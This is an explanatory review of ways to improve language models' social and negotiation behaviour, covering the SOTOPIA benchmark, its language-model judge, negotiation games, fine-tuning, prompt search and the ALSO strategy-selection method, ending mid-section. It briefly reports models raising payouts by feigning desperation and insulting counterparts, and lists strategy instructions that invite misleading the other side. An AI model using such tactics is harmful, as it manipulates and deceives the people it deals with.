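# Improving the social behaviour of language models: steering a frozen model at inference time or fine-tuning its weights

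## The task, the scores and the range of methods

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it is given, which includes instructions, background and the conversation so far. Researchers and companies now use these models for conversations in which one party wants something from another. For example, the model may haggle over a price, try to talk a friend out of a bad idea, or agree with a colleague on how to divide up work.

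Researchers can improve a model's social behaviour in two ways. The first works at inference time, when the model is producing replies, and leaves its weights frozen. Better instructions, a well-chosen strategy or a choice among several draft replies can all change what the counterpart reads. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further and changes its weights. The choice between them depends partly on cost and partly on whether the gains hold outside the conditions that produced them. The answers to both questions depend on how researchers set and score the tasks, and the usual scores can make a gain look larger or smaller than it is.

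### Conversations with a counterpart

Unlike a question about the boiling point of ethanol, most social tasks have no right answer fixed before the model starts writing. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Leo could review her slides or present in her place. Which would help depends on whether Maya can attend, and only she knows that at the start, so Leo has to find out first. Offering to take over sounds kind, but it is the wrong plan if she can present herself.

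The right approach also depends on the counterpart, the other party to the conversation, who may be a human or another model and may be competing or cooperating. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. An appeal to good manners may work if the partner values conformity, but saying how the texting makes you feel may work better if the partner is especially caring. Each reply changes what the next message has to address, and a strategy that worked early in the conversation can stop working later because the counterpart has adjusted to it. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

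Ordinary question-and-answer tests are a poor guide to social skill. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, scored below GPT-3.5 in live conversations, although it had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several standard language tests. It struggled to stay in character and to move the conversation forward. Its failures also made its partners perform worse. In one episode, GPT-4 was trying to find out whether the two characters had a friend in common, but Llama-2 kept leaving the question unanswered, and both models failed.

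### SOTOPIA and its seven scores

Those results come from SOTOPIA, a role-play environment that Zhou and colleagues built and much later work has adopted. It has 90 scenarios and 40 fictional characters, each with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Both parties see the scenario, for instance that one person is selling an antique chair for $100 on his patio. Each also has a private goal. In this example, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. How much each party knows about the other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret, while strangers see none of it.

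The parties then take turns. In each turn, one party speaks, makes a gesture, does something physical, stays silent or leaves. An episode is the whole conversation, and it ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. The full test has 450 tasks, with five pairs of characters for each of the 90 scenarios.

Zhou and colleagues also selected a hard subset. For each task they made a generous estimate of the best score any model might reach (the average plus three standard deviations) and a pessimistic estimate for GPT-4 (its average minus three standard deviations), then kept the 20 tasks with the widest gap. Later papers, starting with *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), count 14 hard scenarios. Both counts can be right, since a task is a scenario with a particular pair of characters and one scenario can supply several tasks. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language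 Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its hard-subset results on 70 conversations, which come from running all five pairs through the 14 scenarios. With so few scenarios, two or three unusual ones can move an average.

Each party receives seven scores at the end of an episode. The example column in the table shows plausible scores for one party. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's and human raters' scores when models played the characters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

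| Dimension | Range | What it rates | Example | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 9 | 0.45 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Change in the relationship; 0 means no real change | 2 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 5 | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Leaks of private information; 0 means none | 0 | 0.22 |
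| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws; 0 means none | 0 | 0.33 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or prospects gained or lost | 1 | 0.62 |
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the party achieved its private goal | 7 | 0.71 |

The main result in many papers is Overall, the plain average of the seven scores. In the example it is (9 + 2 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 7) / 7 = 24/7, or 3.43. Raising goal completion from 7 to 8 would bring it to 25/7, or 3.57. A one-point gain on any other score would also add 0.14, so a model that learns more about its counterpart but gets no better at achieving its goal can show the same rise in Overall as one that closes better deals.

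In the original experiments, all four models averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on secrets and on social rules, so nearly all the difference between them came from the other five scores. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 on goal completion, 9.28 on believability and 3.31 Overall. The Overall score can range from −30/7 (about −4.29) to 40/7 (about 5.71).

Papers do not all use the same scale. *SOTOPIA* gives the financial range as −5 to 5, but *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) gives it as 0 to 10, which raises the highest possible Overall to 45/7, about 6.43. In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging, to get a reward their method can learn from. Since every range is ten points wide, the result equals (Overall + 4.29) / 10, which is 0.77 for the example episode. Percentage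 gains are harder to interpret, because the same half-point rise can produce very different percentages. On the relationship scale, where zero means "no change", a rise from 0.5 to 1 is a 100% improvement and a rise from 3 to 3.5 is 17%.

A model's SOTOPIA score also depends on its conversation partner. *SocialRL* (2026) reports that one trained model's goal score on the hard subset was 6.92 when it talked to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 4.34 when it talked to GPT-5.5. This gap of about 2.6 points is larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to their methods.

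### The judge

SOTOPIA uses a language model as a judge to score conversations in place of human raters, because no formula can measure from a transcript whether a friendship has improved. The original judge, GPT-4, received the same written instructions as the human raters. For each dimension, it had to explain its reasoning and then give a whole-number score. To score goal completion, for example, it first restated the party's goal and then analysed how far the party had got towards it.

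Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of crowd workers on about two hundred episodes. The correlations in the table support its scores for goal completion fairly well, but those for secrets, knowledge and social rules only weakly. Where GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score. The overall score weights all seven dimensions equally, including the poorly supported ones, which is a reason to look at the goal score first.

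Newer checks of language-model judges give mixed results. *SocialArena* (2026) compared four judges with expert annotations on 152 samples. The judges matched the experts' labels 43 to 45% of the time, against 84% for human evaluators. *SocialGym* (2026) tested a judge on games whose rules determine the winner. In 92.5% of the pairs of players with different results, the judge, using SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, gave the higher score to the player who had done better. But the judge could read the outcome in the transcript, and agreement fell to 81% when the goal score was left out. Judges seem to be fairly reliable when the conversation shows who succeeded, and much less so when the evaluation requires social insight.

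Kang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which success depends on facts that may never come up in the conversation. After each episode in their benchmark, HICO-Bench, both parties separately write down the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan satisfies both parties' private conditions, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan. Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a goal score of 8 or more failed these checks. Twelve of the thirteen models had average goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75, but their rates of verified success ranged from 50% to 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but a far lower success rate (52% against 83%). For current models on everyday coordination, a high goal score is therefore weak evidence that the plan would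 work.

Many methods use a judge to supply the signal they learn from, as well as to score the results. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's goal ratings to decide which conversations to train on, and GPT-4 then rated the trained models higher than human raters did. Li and colleagues use one model to score each turn during learning and a different one, GPT-4o, to produce the scores they report. Using separate models helps, although both may still favour the same kind of polite, agreeable conversation.

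### Two games that need no judge

Negotiation games avoid the problem because success in them can be calculated. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) separates games in which players mostly choose actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma or poker, from games in which talking is central, such as negotiation or Diplomacy. The two games here belong to the second group. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted both from NegotiationArena, an earlier test platform.

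In the buyer-seller game, the seller has a private production cost of 43 and the buyer has a private budget of 63. If they agree on a price p, the seller earns p − 43 and the buyer earns 63 − p. At a price of 50, for example, the seller earns 7 and the buyer earns 13. Their earnings always add up to 20, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Both still do better at any price strictly between 43 and 63 than with no deal, which pays each of them zero. NegotiationArena used 40 and 60, but Liu and colleagues changed the numbers after finding that the game is harder for the models when the values are not multiples of five.

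The resource exchange game leaves much more room for cooperation. One party holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other holds 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each values the resource it has plenty of at 0.5 a unit and the one it is short of at 2.5, so every one-for-one swap gains each side 2. If they swap all 25 units, each side gains 50. But if the first party gets all 25 units of Y for only 5 of X, it gains 60, the other side gains nothing, and the total gain falls from 100 to 60. One party's score can therefore rise because the trade is better for both or because it is worse overall, and that score alone is not enough to tell which.

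An episode of either game lasts up to ten turns by default, and each turn combines a formal move (propose, accept, reject or wait) with a free-form message. Liu and colleagues have the same two parties play repeatedly with access to the record of earlier episodes, so a method can learn about its counterpart. Who plays which role and who moves first both strongly affect the outcome, so a fair comparison has to control for them.

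The games measure none of what SOTOPIA's other scores try to capture. In the NegotiationArena experiments that Feng and colleagues describe, models raised their payouts by pretending to be desperate and by insulting the other side, which counts as an improvement under an arithmetic score.

### What training does to a model

There are several ways to train a model's weights on social interaction, and papers often combine them.

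Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example conversations. For each turn, the input is everything the speaker could see at that point, and the target is what the speaker did. Training adjusts the weights to make the target more probable. Wang and colleagues took some of their examples from GPT-4 talking to itself and some from the better-rated conversations of Mistral-7B, the model they were training. They call training on the second kind "self-reinforcement" and class it as a form of reinforcement learning, though the training step is the same for both.

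Preference training uses pairs of replies, or of longer stretches of dialogue, in which one is better than the other. Training adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This lets the model learn from bad examples as well as good ones, which imitation alone does not allow.

In reinforcement learning, the model holds its own conversations, often with a copy of itself (self-play), and each conversation receives a reward from a judge or from the rules of a game. Training then makes the replies that led to higher rewards more likely. The reward usually comes at the end, after as many as 20 turns, so it is hard to tell which turns contributed to it. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) therefore distributes a judge's ratings across the individual messages.

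Much of this training uses low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which reduce the computing resources it needs. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original table W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A; the model then computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers, while adapters of width 16 for it have 131,072, less than 1% as many. LoRA counts as fine-tuning even though W stays fixed, because the model behaves differently when given the same prompt.

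### From the instruction text to the weights

The methods form a rough scale according to what they update and when.

| What changes | When | How it affects the reply | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction text | During use, every few turns or between episodes | A search procedure rewrites part of the prompt and builds on the versions that scored well | None |
| The choice of strategy | During use, at each turn | A selection mechanism outside the model picks a strategy instruction, such as "trade concessions", from a list | None, or a small network that predicts scores |
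| The choice of reply | During use, at each turn | In best-of-N, the model drafts N replies and sends the one that a score or simulation ranks highest | None, or a scorer |
| A separate planner | Before use | The planner chooses the strategy and a frozen model writes the words | The planner |
| The model's own weights | Before use | The model itself responds differently | The model, wholly or through adapters |

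Methods further down the table do more of their work before the first real conversation. Li and colleagues' main criticism of the last two rows is that adding a new strategy, or coping with counterparts who behave in new ways, usually means collecting data and training again. Methods higher up can adjust in the middle of a conversation, but each reply may need extra calls to a model.

"Frozen" describes only the language model. Li and colleagues keep their language model fixed, but after every turn they train a small network in their selection mechanism on a judge's scores. Methods advertised as needing "no fine-tuning" may still involve a fair amount of training in other components.

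Best-of-N with a trained scorer is the hardest method to classify. Liu and colleagues rank candidate replies with an untrained model that imitates the counterpart, and they call their method inference-time. If the ranking is instead done by a scorer trained on thousands of past conversations, the method could be classified either way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counts it as "post-training". It is still a frozen-model method in the sense that the weights of the model writing the replies don't change, but it requires training a scorer, which may fail on conversations unlike those it learned from.

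## Changing the instructions: prompt search and turn-by-turn strategy selection

The easiest way to change a frozen model's behaviour is to give it better instructions. This needs no training, and anyone can read and edit the instructions. The hard part is knowing which instructions help. People can work this out by hand, or a program can write and test many prompts. A selection mechanism can also choose a new strategy instruction at every turn, which is useful if the best strategy changes during the conversation.

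### Instructions written by hand

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their prompts and from chance. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and a trial round then tested their prompts on an unseen case, the sale of a used table. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The lease and the job offer each involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

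GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, from 0 to 100. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, and in the negotiations with several issues they earned more points on average. But among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents claimed more. A warm prompt is therefore better when failing to reach a deal would be a serious loss, but a firmer one should earn more when a deal is nearly certain anyway. These are correlations, though. Entrants chose their own wording, and the analysis included only warmth and dominance, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

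### Letting a model write the instruction

*NegotiationGym* (2025) revises instructions automatically with a "coach" model, which reads the transcript after each negotiation and writes one new sentence of strategy for the next. The sentence must use a recognised tactic, such as anchoring (opening with a number that pulls later offers towards it). It must also leave out the names and prices from the negotiation just finished, so that the advice can be reused.

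Advice like this can sound sensible but be wrong, so *Agent-Pro* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adds a check for card games. After a game, the model writes new guidance about its own play and its opponents, then replays the game with the same cards and opponents. It keeps the guidance only if its score improves, and gives up on that game after three failed attempts. The guidance then has to work in new games, where the players swap hands and seats to cancel out luck.

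The benefit varied a lot by model. In Blackjack, learning raised Llama2-70B's win rate from 8.0% to 23.1%, but GPT-4 won 40.4% of its games with learning and 40.6% without. Over 900 games, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so GPT-4 showed no measurable gain. The replay check is also hard to apply to real conversations, because a person who has heard one version of an argument can't respond to another as if they hadn't.

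The best-known search methods come from tasks with right answers, such as school maths. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which uses one model to write instructions and another to test them. The first model's prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and three sample questions. At each step, it writes eight new instructions meant to score higher. The second model answers a fixed set of questions under each new instruction, and the results go back into the list. By default, OPRO runs for 200 steps, which produces 1,600 instructions.

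OPRO started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the maths questions used for the search. At the sixth step it found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. Its best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This scored 80.2% on separate test questions, compared with 71.8% for the widely used "Let's think step by step."

Small changes in wording had large effects. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% on the test questions, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with the instruction that scored 71.8%, scored only 49.4%. Few people would have guessed this, which is a good reason to search. But because results are so sensitive to wording, a search can also pick wording that happens to suit the questions it used. Yang and colleagues' scores were often 5% to 20% higher on the search questions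 than on the test questions. The score on material that the search never used is therefore a better measure of a searched prompt.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) breeds new prompts from a population of existing ones. It picks two prompts as parents, with chances proportional to their scores. If three prompts score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, their chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. A language model combines the parents into a new prompt (crossover) and then alters part of it (mutation). After each round, the method keeps only the best prompts. Another version finds the places where two prompts differ, mutates only those parts and merges them into the best prompt so far. This version averaged 77.1% on seven text-classification tasks with a small model, against 71.1% for hand-written instructions.

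EvoPrompt depends more on its starting prompts. When Yang and colleagues started it with two generic prompts for the maths questions, it made the results worse. They attributed this to the model writing the prompts never seeing an example of the task. With more specific starting prompts on another task, one version of EvoPrompt did improve. They were testing a rival to their own method, OPRO, but their explanation is plausible, and removing the sample questions from OPRO also hurt its results.

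Both methods rely on a language model to guess what to try next. In *Use Your INSTINCT*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead treated the choice of instruction as a bandit problem. Each instruction has an unknown payoff, and the algorithm must divide a limited number of tries between instructions that have done well and ones that might turn out better.

INSTINCT trains a small neural network on the instructions tested so far, and the network predicts how well an untested one will score. The method then picks the option with the highest value of

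predicted score + ν × uncertainty,

where ν sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. With ν = 1, a prediction of 0.65 with an uncertainty of 0.15 beats a prediction of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, because 0.80 is more than 0.75. Lin and colleagues tested 40 random options and then 125 that the method chose. INSTINCT found the best, or joint best, instruction on 11 of 20 harder language tasks, though not reliably: on a task about finding the second letter of a word, its instructions averaged 10% accuracy and an older method's averaged 75%.

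### What a fixed test set assumes

OPRO, EvoPrompt and INSTINCT all judge an instruction by its average score on a fixed set of examples. For an instruction ρ, Lin and colleagues write this as

h(ρ) = (1/n) × [s(f(ρ, x₁), y₁) + … + s(f(ρ, xₙ), yₙ)],

where each x is a question, y is its correct answer, f(ρ, x) is the model's reply and s scores that reply. The questions stay the same whatever the instruction, so an instruction that scores well today should score about as well tomorrow.

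Conversations don't have this stability, because the counterpart reacts to what the model writes. Test scenarios can still include a simulated counterpart that replies. The average score then measures how well the instruction works against that counterpart, as long as the counterpart keeps reacting in the same way. Suppose the instruction "mention another interested buyer" averages 0.8 in tests with a trusting counterpart. It may score only 0.4 once the real counterpart has heard the line twice and stopped believing it. More tests with the trusting counterpart would make the 0.8 estimate more precise but wouldn't detect this drop.

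*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence on how well searched prompts work when conditions change. It used a search to optimise prompts under one arrangement of information, then kept them fixed while the arrangement changed. Granite 3.3-8B tended to benefit more from its prompts under the original arrangement, while Command R7B, SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B tended to benefit more when the arrangement was reversed. It would be hard to predict from a model's original scores which arrangement would give it the larger benefit.

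A gain on a social test can also come from a change that isn't social. On *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for everyday interactions between people and robots, prompt search helped a model that often failed to use the tool for speaking its replies aloud, but not one that already used its tools. It makes sense to read the transcripts to see what changed before crediting a prompt found by search with better social judgement.

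The search should also use only information the model will have when it is in use. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which evolves a strategy text for a negotiating agent, hides the counterpart's private information from the model that rewrites the text. Otherwise the rewritten text could call for moves that the agent can't carry out without that information.

### ALSO: choosing a strategy at every turn

ALSO (Adversarial Online Strategy Optimization), which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses a strategy instruction from a list at every turn. It learns from the results during the conversation, so it has no separate test phase. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025), which shares two authors with ALSO, had already used a similar approach, treating whole prompts as the options in an adversarial bandit. "Adversarial" here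 means that the method doesn't assume stable rewards; the conversation partner may be friendly.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 12 strategy instructions based on ideas from social science:

| Strategy | What the instruction tells the model to do |
|---|---|
| Integrative negotiation | Treat the disagreement as a shared problem and look for mutual gains |
| Reciprocity | Make a small concession early to invite one in return |
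| Outside alternatives | Hint at other attractive offers and press for a quick agreement |
| Self-presentation | Play down interest in the things that matter most |
| Tit-for-tat | Start cooperatively, then copy the counterpart's last move |
| Rational choice | Leave emotion out and spell out the trade-offs |
| Face-saving | Acknowledge the counterpart's position before giving another view |
| Constructive controversy | Present the disagreement as a way to find a better solution |
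| Interdependence | Point out what both sides lose if they fail to agree |
| Graduated concessions (GRIT) | Break a deadlock with a small conciliatory step |
| Active listening | Ask open questions to bring out unspoken concerns |
| Logrolling | Give way on what matters less in return for what matters more |

Most of these are cooperative, although the instructions on outside alternatives and self-presentation invite the model to mislead its counterpart.

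Before the conversation starts, ALSO adds each strategy to the character's description and converts the combined text into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this case, that represents what a text means, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. ALSO makes an embedding of the conversation so far.
2. A small neural network takes this embedding together with that of each strategy and predicts the reward each strategy would earn, from 0 to 1.
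3. ALSO picks a strategy at random, giving much better chances to those with higher running scores.
4. The language model writes its message with the chosen strategy in its prompt. The counterpart replies.
5. A judge scores the result, and the small network trains on that score.
6. ALSO updates the running score of every strategy, including those it didn't use.

The embeddings let the network apply what it learns about one strategy to others with a similar meaning. This helps because an episode has at most 20 turns, which leaves little time to try 12 strategies separately.

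Step 3 uses exponential weights. If Sₖ is the running score of strategy k, its chance of selection is

exp(η × Sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(η × S) over all the strategies.

The setting η controls how strongly ALSO favours the leaders, and Li and colleagues give its value as 10. The update in step 6 is

new Sₖ = 0.9 × old Sₖ + predicted reward for k.

Multiplying by 0.9 each turn makes a prediction from ten turns ago count about a third as much as a new one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a strategy that worked early on can lose its lead.

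Take three strategies with running scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7, and suppose the network now predicts rewards of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6:

| Strategy | Score | Chance of selection | Predicted reward | New score | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 70.5% | 0.3 | 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.10 | 4.1% |
| B | 1.9 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.7 = 2.41 | 90.4% |
| C | 1.7 | 3.5% | 0.6 | 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.6 = 2.13 | 5.5% |

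The first set of chances can be checked by subtracting the top score from each score and multiplying by 10, which gives 0, −1 and −3. The exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which add up to 1.418, so A's chance is 1 / 1.418, or 70.5%. A single set of predictions then moved A from clearly the most likely choice to the least likely.

With these settings, small differences in the predictions can largely determine which strategy is chosen. If the network keeps predicting 0.05 more for one strategy than for another, the gap between their running scores grows towards 0.5, and the favoured strategy becomes about 150 times as likely to be chosen as the other (e⁵ ≈ 148). Adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the chances unchanged. In the published algorithm, the prediction ALSO makes at the start of a turn doesn't affect its choice of strategy until the next turn.

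### Results on SOTOPIA

Li and colleagues tested ALSO on SOTOPIA, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing both characters and GPT-4o giving the final scores. Their project page adds results for Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows the Overall score.

| Method | DeepSeek, all scenarios | DeepSeek, hard | Qwen, all scenarios | Qwen, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 3.62 | 3.02 | 3.68 | 3.35 |
| OPRO | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.69 | 3.24 |
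| EvoPrompt | 3.74 | 3.29 | 3.83 | 3.49 |
| INSTINCT | 3.85 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.67 |
| ALSO | 3.89 | 3.53 | 3.88 | 3.65 |

The OPRO scores for DeepSeek come from the project page. The paper gives 3.69 and 3.24, which are the same as the Qwen scores and look like a copying error. The difference doesn't affect the main comparison, because INSTINCT is the strongest baseline with either set of scores.

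ALSO clearly beats using no strategy, by 0.27 on all scenarios and about 0.5 on the hard ones with DeepSeek. Its lead over INSTINCT is much less certain, at 0.04 on all scenarios and 0.10 on the hard subset. INSTINCT is slightly ahead with Qwen on the hard subset, and it also has a higher goal score across all scenarios with DeepSeek (8.51 against 8.50).

The reported standard errors make the hard-subset lead look more certain than it is. The averages are consistent with 140 scores, two for each of 70 conversations. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the goal score on this subset but 0.08 on the full set, which has more than six times as many conversations, though the smaller sample should have the larger error. If scores vary as much on the hard subset as elsewhere, the standard error would be about 0.2 for goals and 0.05 for Overall. ALSO's Overall lead of 0.10 would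 then be only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and chance could easily explain it. Its lead over using no strategy would still be convincing.

The other two baselines, OPRO and EvoPrompt, were probably weaker than they could have been. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote their new prompts, although the characters used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr found that OPRO has limited success when small models write the prompts. The OPRO prompt that Li and colleagues used left out examples of the task, which Yang and colleagues had found to be essential. OPRO also had only about four chances to write a new prompt in each conversation, compared with 1,600 instructions in its original default setting. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a thorough prompt search would do.

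### Where the gain comes from

On the hard subset, ALSO raised the goal score from 6.52 to 7.11, the relationship score from 1.32 to 2.43 and the knowledge score from 4.37 to 5.47. The goal score accounts for about a sixth of the improvement in the Overall score, and the relationship and knowledge scores together account for more than 60%. Li and colleagues describe the relationship gain as 84%, which is 1.1 points from a low starting score. ALSO seems to make conversations friendlier, with a smaller effect on whether the characters get what they want. It may also make conversations more informative, but the judge's knowledge scores are less reliable.

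In the main experiments, both characters used ALSO, each with its own selection mechanism, so both sides of the conversation received strategic advice, much of it telling them to cooperate. Someone who deploys a negotiating agent usually controls only one side. When Li and colleagues let only one character adapt, scores were lower than when both did, for both DeepSeek and Qwen. They also report gains for ALSO when different models play the two characters. Still, the 0.5-point improvement on the hard subset is not a good estimate of what one party would gain by adopting ALSO alone.

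In one of the paper's examples, Hendrick and Lily are dividing up some fruit. Without strategies, they leave an apple unclaimed and their combined value is 10. With ALSO, they discuss what each likes best, share out everything and reach 14, an improvement that can be checked by adding up the values. In another example, Sophia wants her cousin's partner Jasmine to move out, and Jasmine wants to stay. Without strategies, they repeat themselves until time runs out. With ALSO, they agree that Jasmine will stay a couple more weeks, and the judge gives a reward of about 0.89. That may be a good compromise, but Sophia's goal was to tell Jasmine that she was no longer welcome. Because the reward is an average that includes relationships and social norms, Sophia can score well by giving ground.

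### Testing the parts of ALSO

Li and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method and varied the list of strategies, running one conversation for each of the 14 hard scenarios.

| Version | Overall |
|---|---|
| Full method: 12 strategies from 6 categories | 3.91 |
| Usually the top strategy, sometimes a random one, in place of exponential weights | 3.61 |
| No fading of old scores | 3.57 |
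| No embedding of the conversation | 3.51 |
| No prediction network | 3.33 |
| 6 strategies | 3.45 |
| 24 strategies | 3.61 |
| 48 strategies | 3.29 |
| 12 strategies from 4 categories | 3.40 |
| 12 strategies from 2 categories | 3.01 |

The prediction network appears to matter most. Without it, ALSO can learn only from strategies it has already used in the conversation. Performance peaks at 12 strategies for a similar reason, since with 48 options and at most 20 turns, ALSO never tries most of them. Variety also matters, as 12 rewordings of ideas from two categories did much worse than 12 instructions drawn from six. A short list of clearly different strategies therefore looks like a better start for a similar system than a long list of variations. A version that added rewordings of its best strategies during use did about as well as the standard one, at 3.92, with a higher goal score (8.39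 against 7.93).

These results come from 14 conversations per version, or 28 scores. Judging by how much scores vary in the main experiment, the difference between two versions has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The 0.58 drop from removing the network is hard to attribute to chance. Changing the selection rule lowered scores by 0.30, about twice the standard error, which is suggestive but could easily shrink in a larger test.

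The full method also scores 3.91 here but 3.53 in the main results on the same hard scenarios. A smaller sample may explain part of the gap, and the settings may also differ. The paper lists only η = 10, but the instructions in Li and colleagues' code repository use η = 0.5 for the main hard-subset experiment and η = 10 for a smaller run. If the smaller run produced the 3.91, the two scores come from noticeably different versions of the method. With η = 0.5, the choice among the three strategies in the worked example would be close to random, with chances of 36%, 34% and 31% before the update and 31%, 37% and 32% after it.

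The paper doesn't compare ALSO with a version that picks one of the 12 strategies at random each turn, or with one that uses the same strategy throughout, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing well and how much from simply having social advice in the prompt. Li and colleagues' breakdown by strategy suggests that the advice itself helps a lot. Across all 450 tasks, every strategy averaged higher than the 3.79 for no strategy. The best two, rational choice and constructive controversy, averaged 4.00, and most of the others were between 3.86 and 3.92. This isn't a clean test, because ALSO chose when to use each strategy and may have used some mainly in easier conversations. The poor result with only two categories is also evidence against the idea that any advice will do, although it comes from the small sample.

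The comparison with INSTINCT raises a similar doubt. INSTINCT was designed to predict scores from the instruction alone, and the code repository labels the version tested as running without conversation context. It trails ALSO by only 0.10 in the main experiment, yet removing the conversation embedding from ALSO lowers its score by 0.40 in the 14-conversation tests. INSTINCT's other features could make up the difference, but a simpler possibility is that the small tests exaggerate how much each part of ALSO contributes.

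The network may be more complicated than it needs to be. The original two-layer version scored 3.53. A one-layer version scored 3.73, and even a linear model, which Li and colleagues describe as too simple for the task, scored 3.65. They adopted the one-layer network for their revised system.

### The judge and the changing counterpart

ALSO needs a judge to score every turn during the conversation. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2. When they tried other models as the judge, Overall ranged from 3.59 with Qwen2.5-72B to 3.91 with DeepSeek-V3.2. That range of 0.32 is as large as some of the effects in their tests of individual parts, although they call the method robust to the choice of judge. A company that used ALSO with customers would have no final score to show whether the turn-by-turn judge was rewarding the wrong thing.

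The network's predictions agree well with the judge's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean exactly the same order). But rewards tend to rise during the first five turns, and some conversations go better than others, so a network could reach a high correlation by learning only how well a conversation is going, not which strategy to use next. ALSO can check its predictions only for the strategies it tries.

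Li and colleagues argue for choosing the strategy again at every turn because a strategy's value changes during a conversation. They found that the average reward for the same strategy varied from turn to turn, with a variance of 0.004 to 0.015 (a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.12) on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this variation may come from a counterpart that adapts, but the measurements don't separate that from the effect of timing. An offer to trade concessions, for example, may be worth more after both sides have explained what they want, even if the counterpart's way of reacting never changes.

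The word "adversarial" can also suggest more protection than ALSO offers. Bandit researchers have proved limits on regret, the reward lost compared with the best single option chosen in hindsight, for some algorithms. Kim and Yun, in *Adversarial Bandits Against Arbitrary Strategies*, prove such limits even when the best option keeps switching, though the limits loosen as switches become more frequent. Li and colleagues do not claim a limit on regret for ALSO. It uses the selection rule of a standard algorithm, EXP3, but bases its scores on a network's predictions. If the network underrates a strategy, ALSO may not try it often enough to reveal the error.

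## Producing several replies and choosing one by simulation

ALSO picks a strategy before the model writes its message. Best-of-N has the model write several drafts and then chooses one. This helps only if at least one draft is better than the model's usual reply and the ranking can identify it. In social tasks, ranking the drafts correctly is usually harder than generating a better one.

### Why judging single replies is a weak guide

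Suppose a seller in the buyer-seller game has a cost of 43 and the buyer offers 50. The seller's model drafts three replies. The first accepts, the second asks for 58 and gives a reason, and the third threatens to end the talks. Accepting earns 7. Either of the other replies might lead to a deal at 56, which earns 13, or to no deal, which earns nothing, depending on how this buyer reacts over the next few turns.

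A judge that reads the conversation so far and the three drafts has to guess those reactions. It can assess how polite or well argued each draft is, but those qualities may have little to do with the final price. A scorer trained on finished conversations could do better, but training it requires collecting those conversations first. The alternative is to simulate how the conversation would continue after each draft.

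### Tree search over dialogue moves

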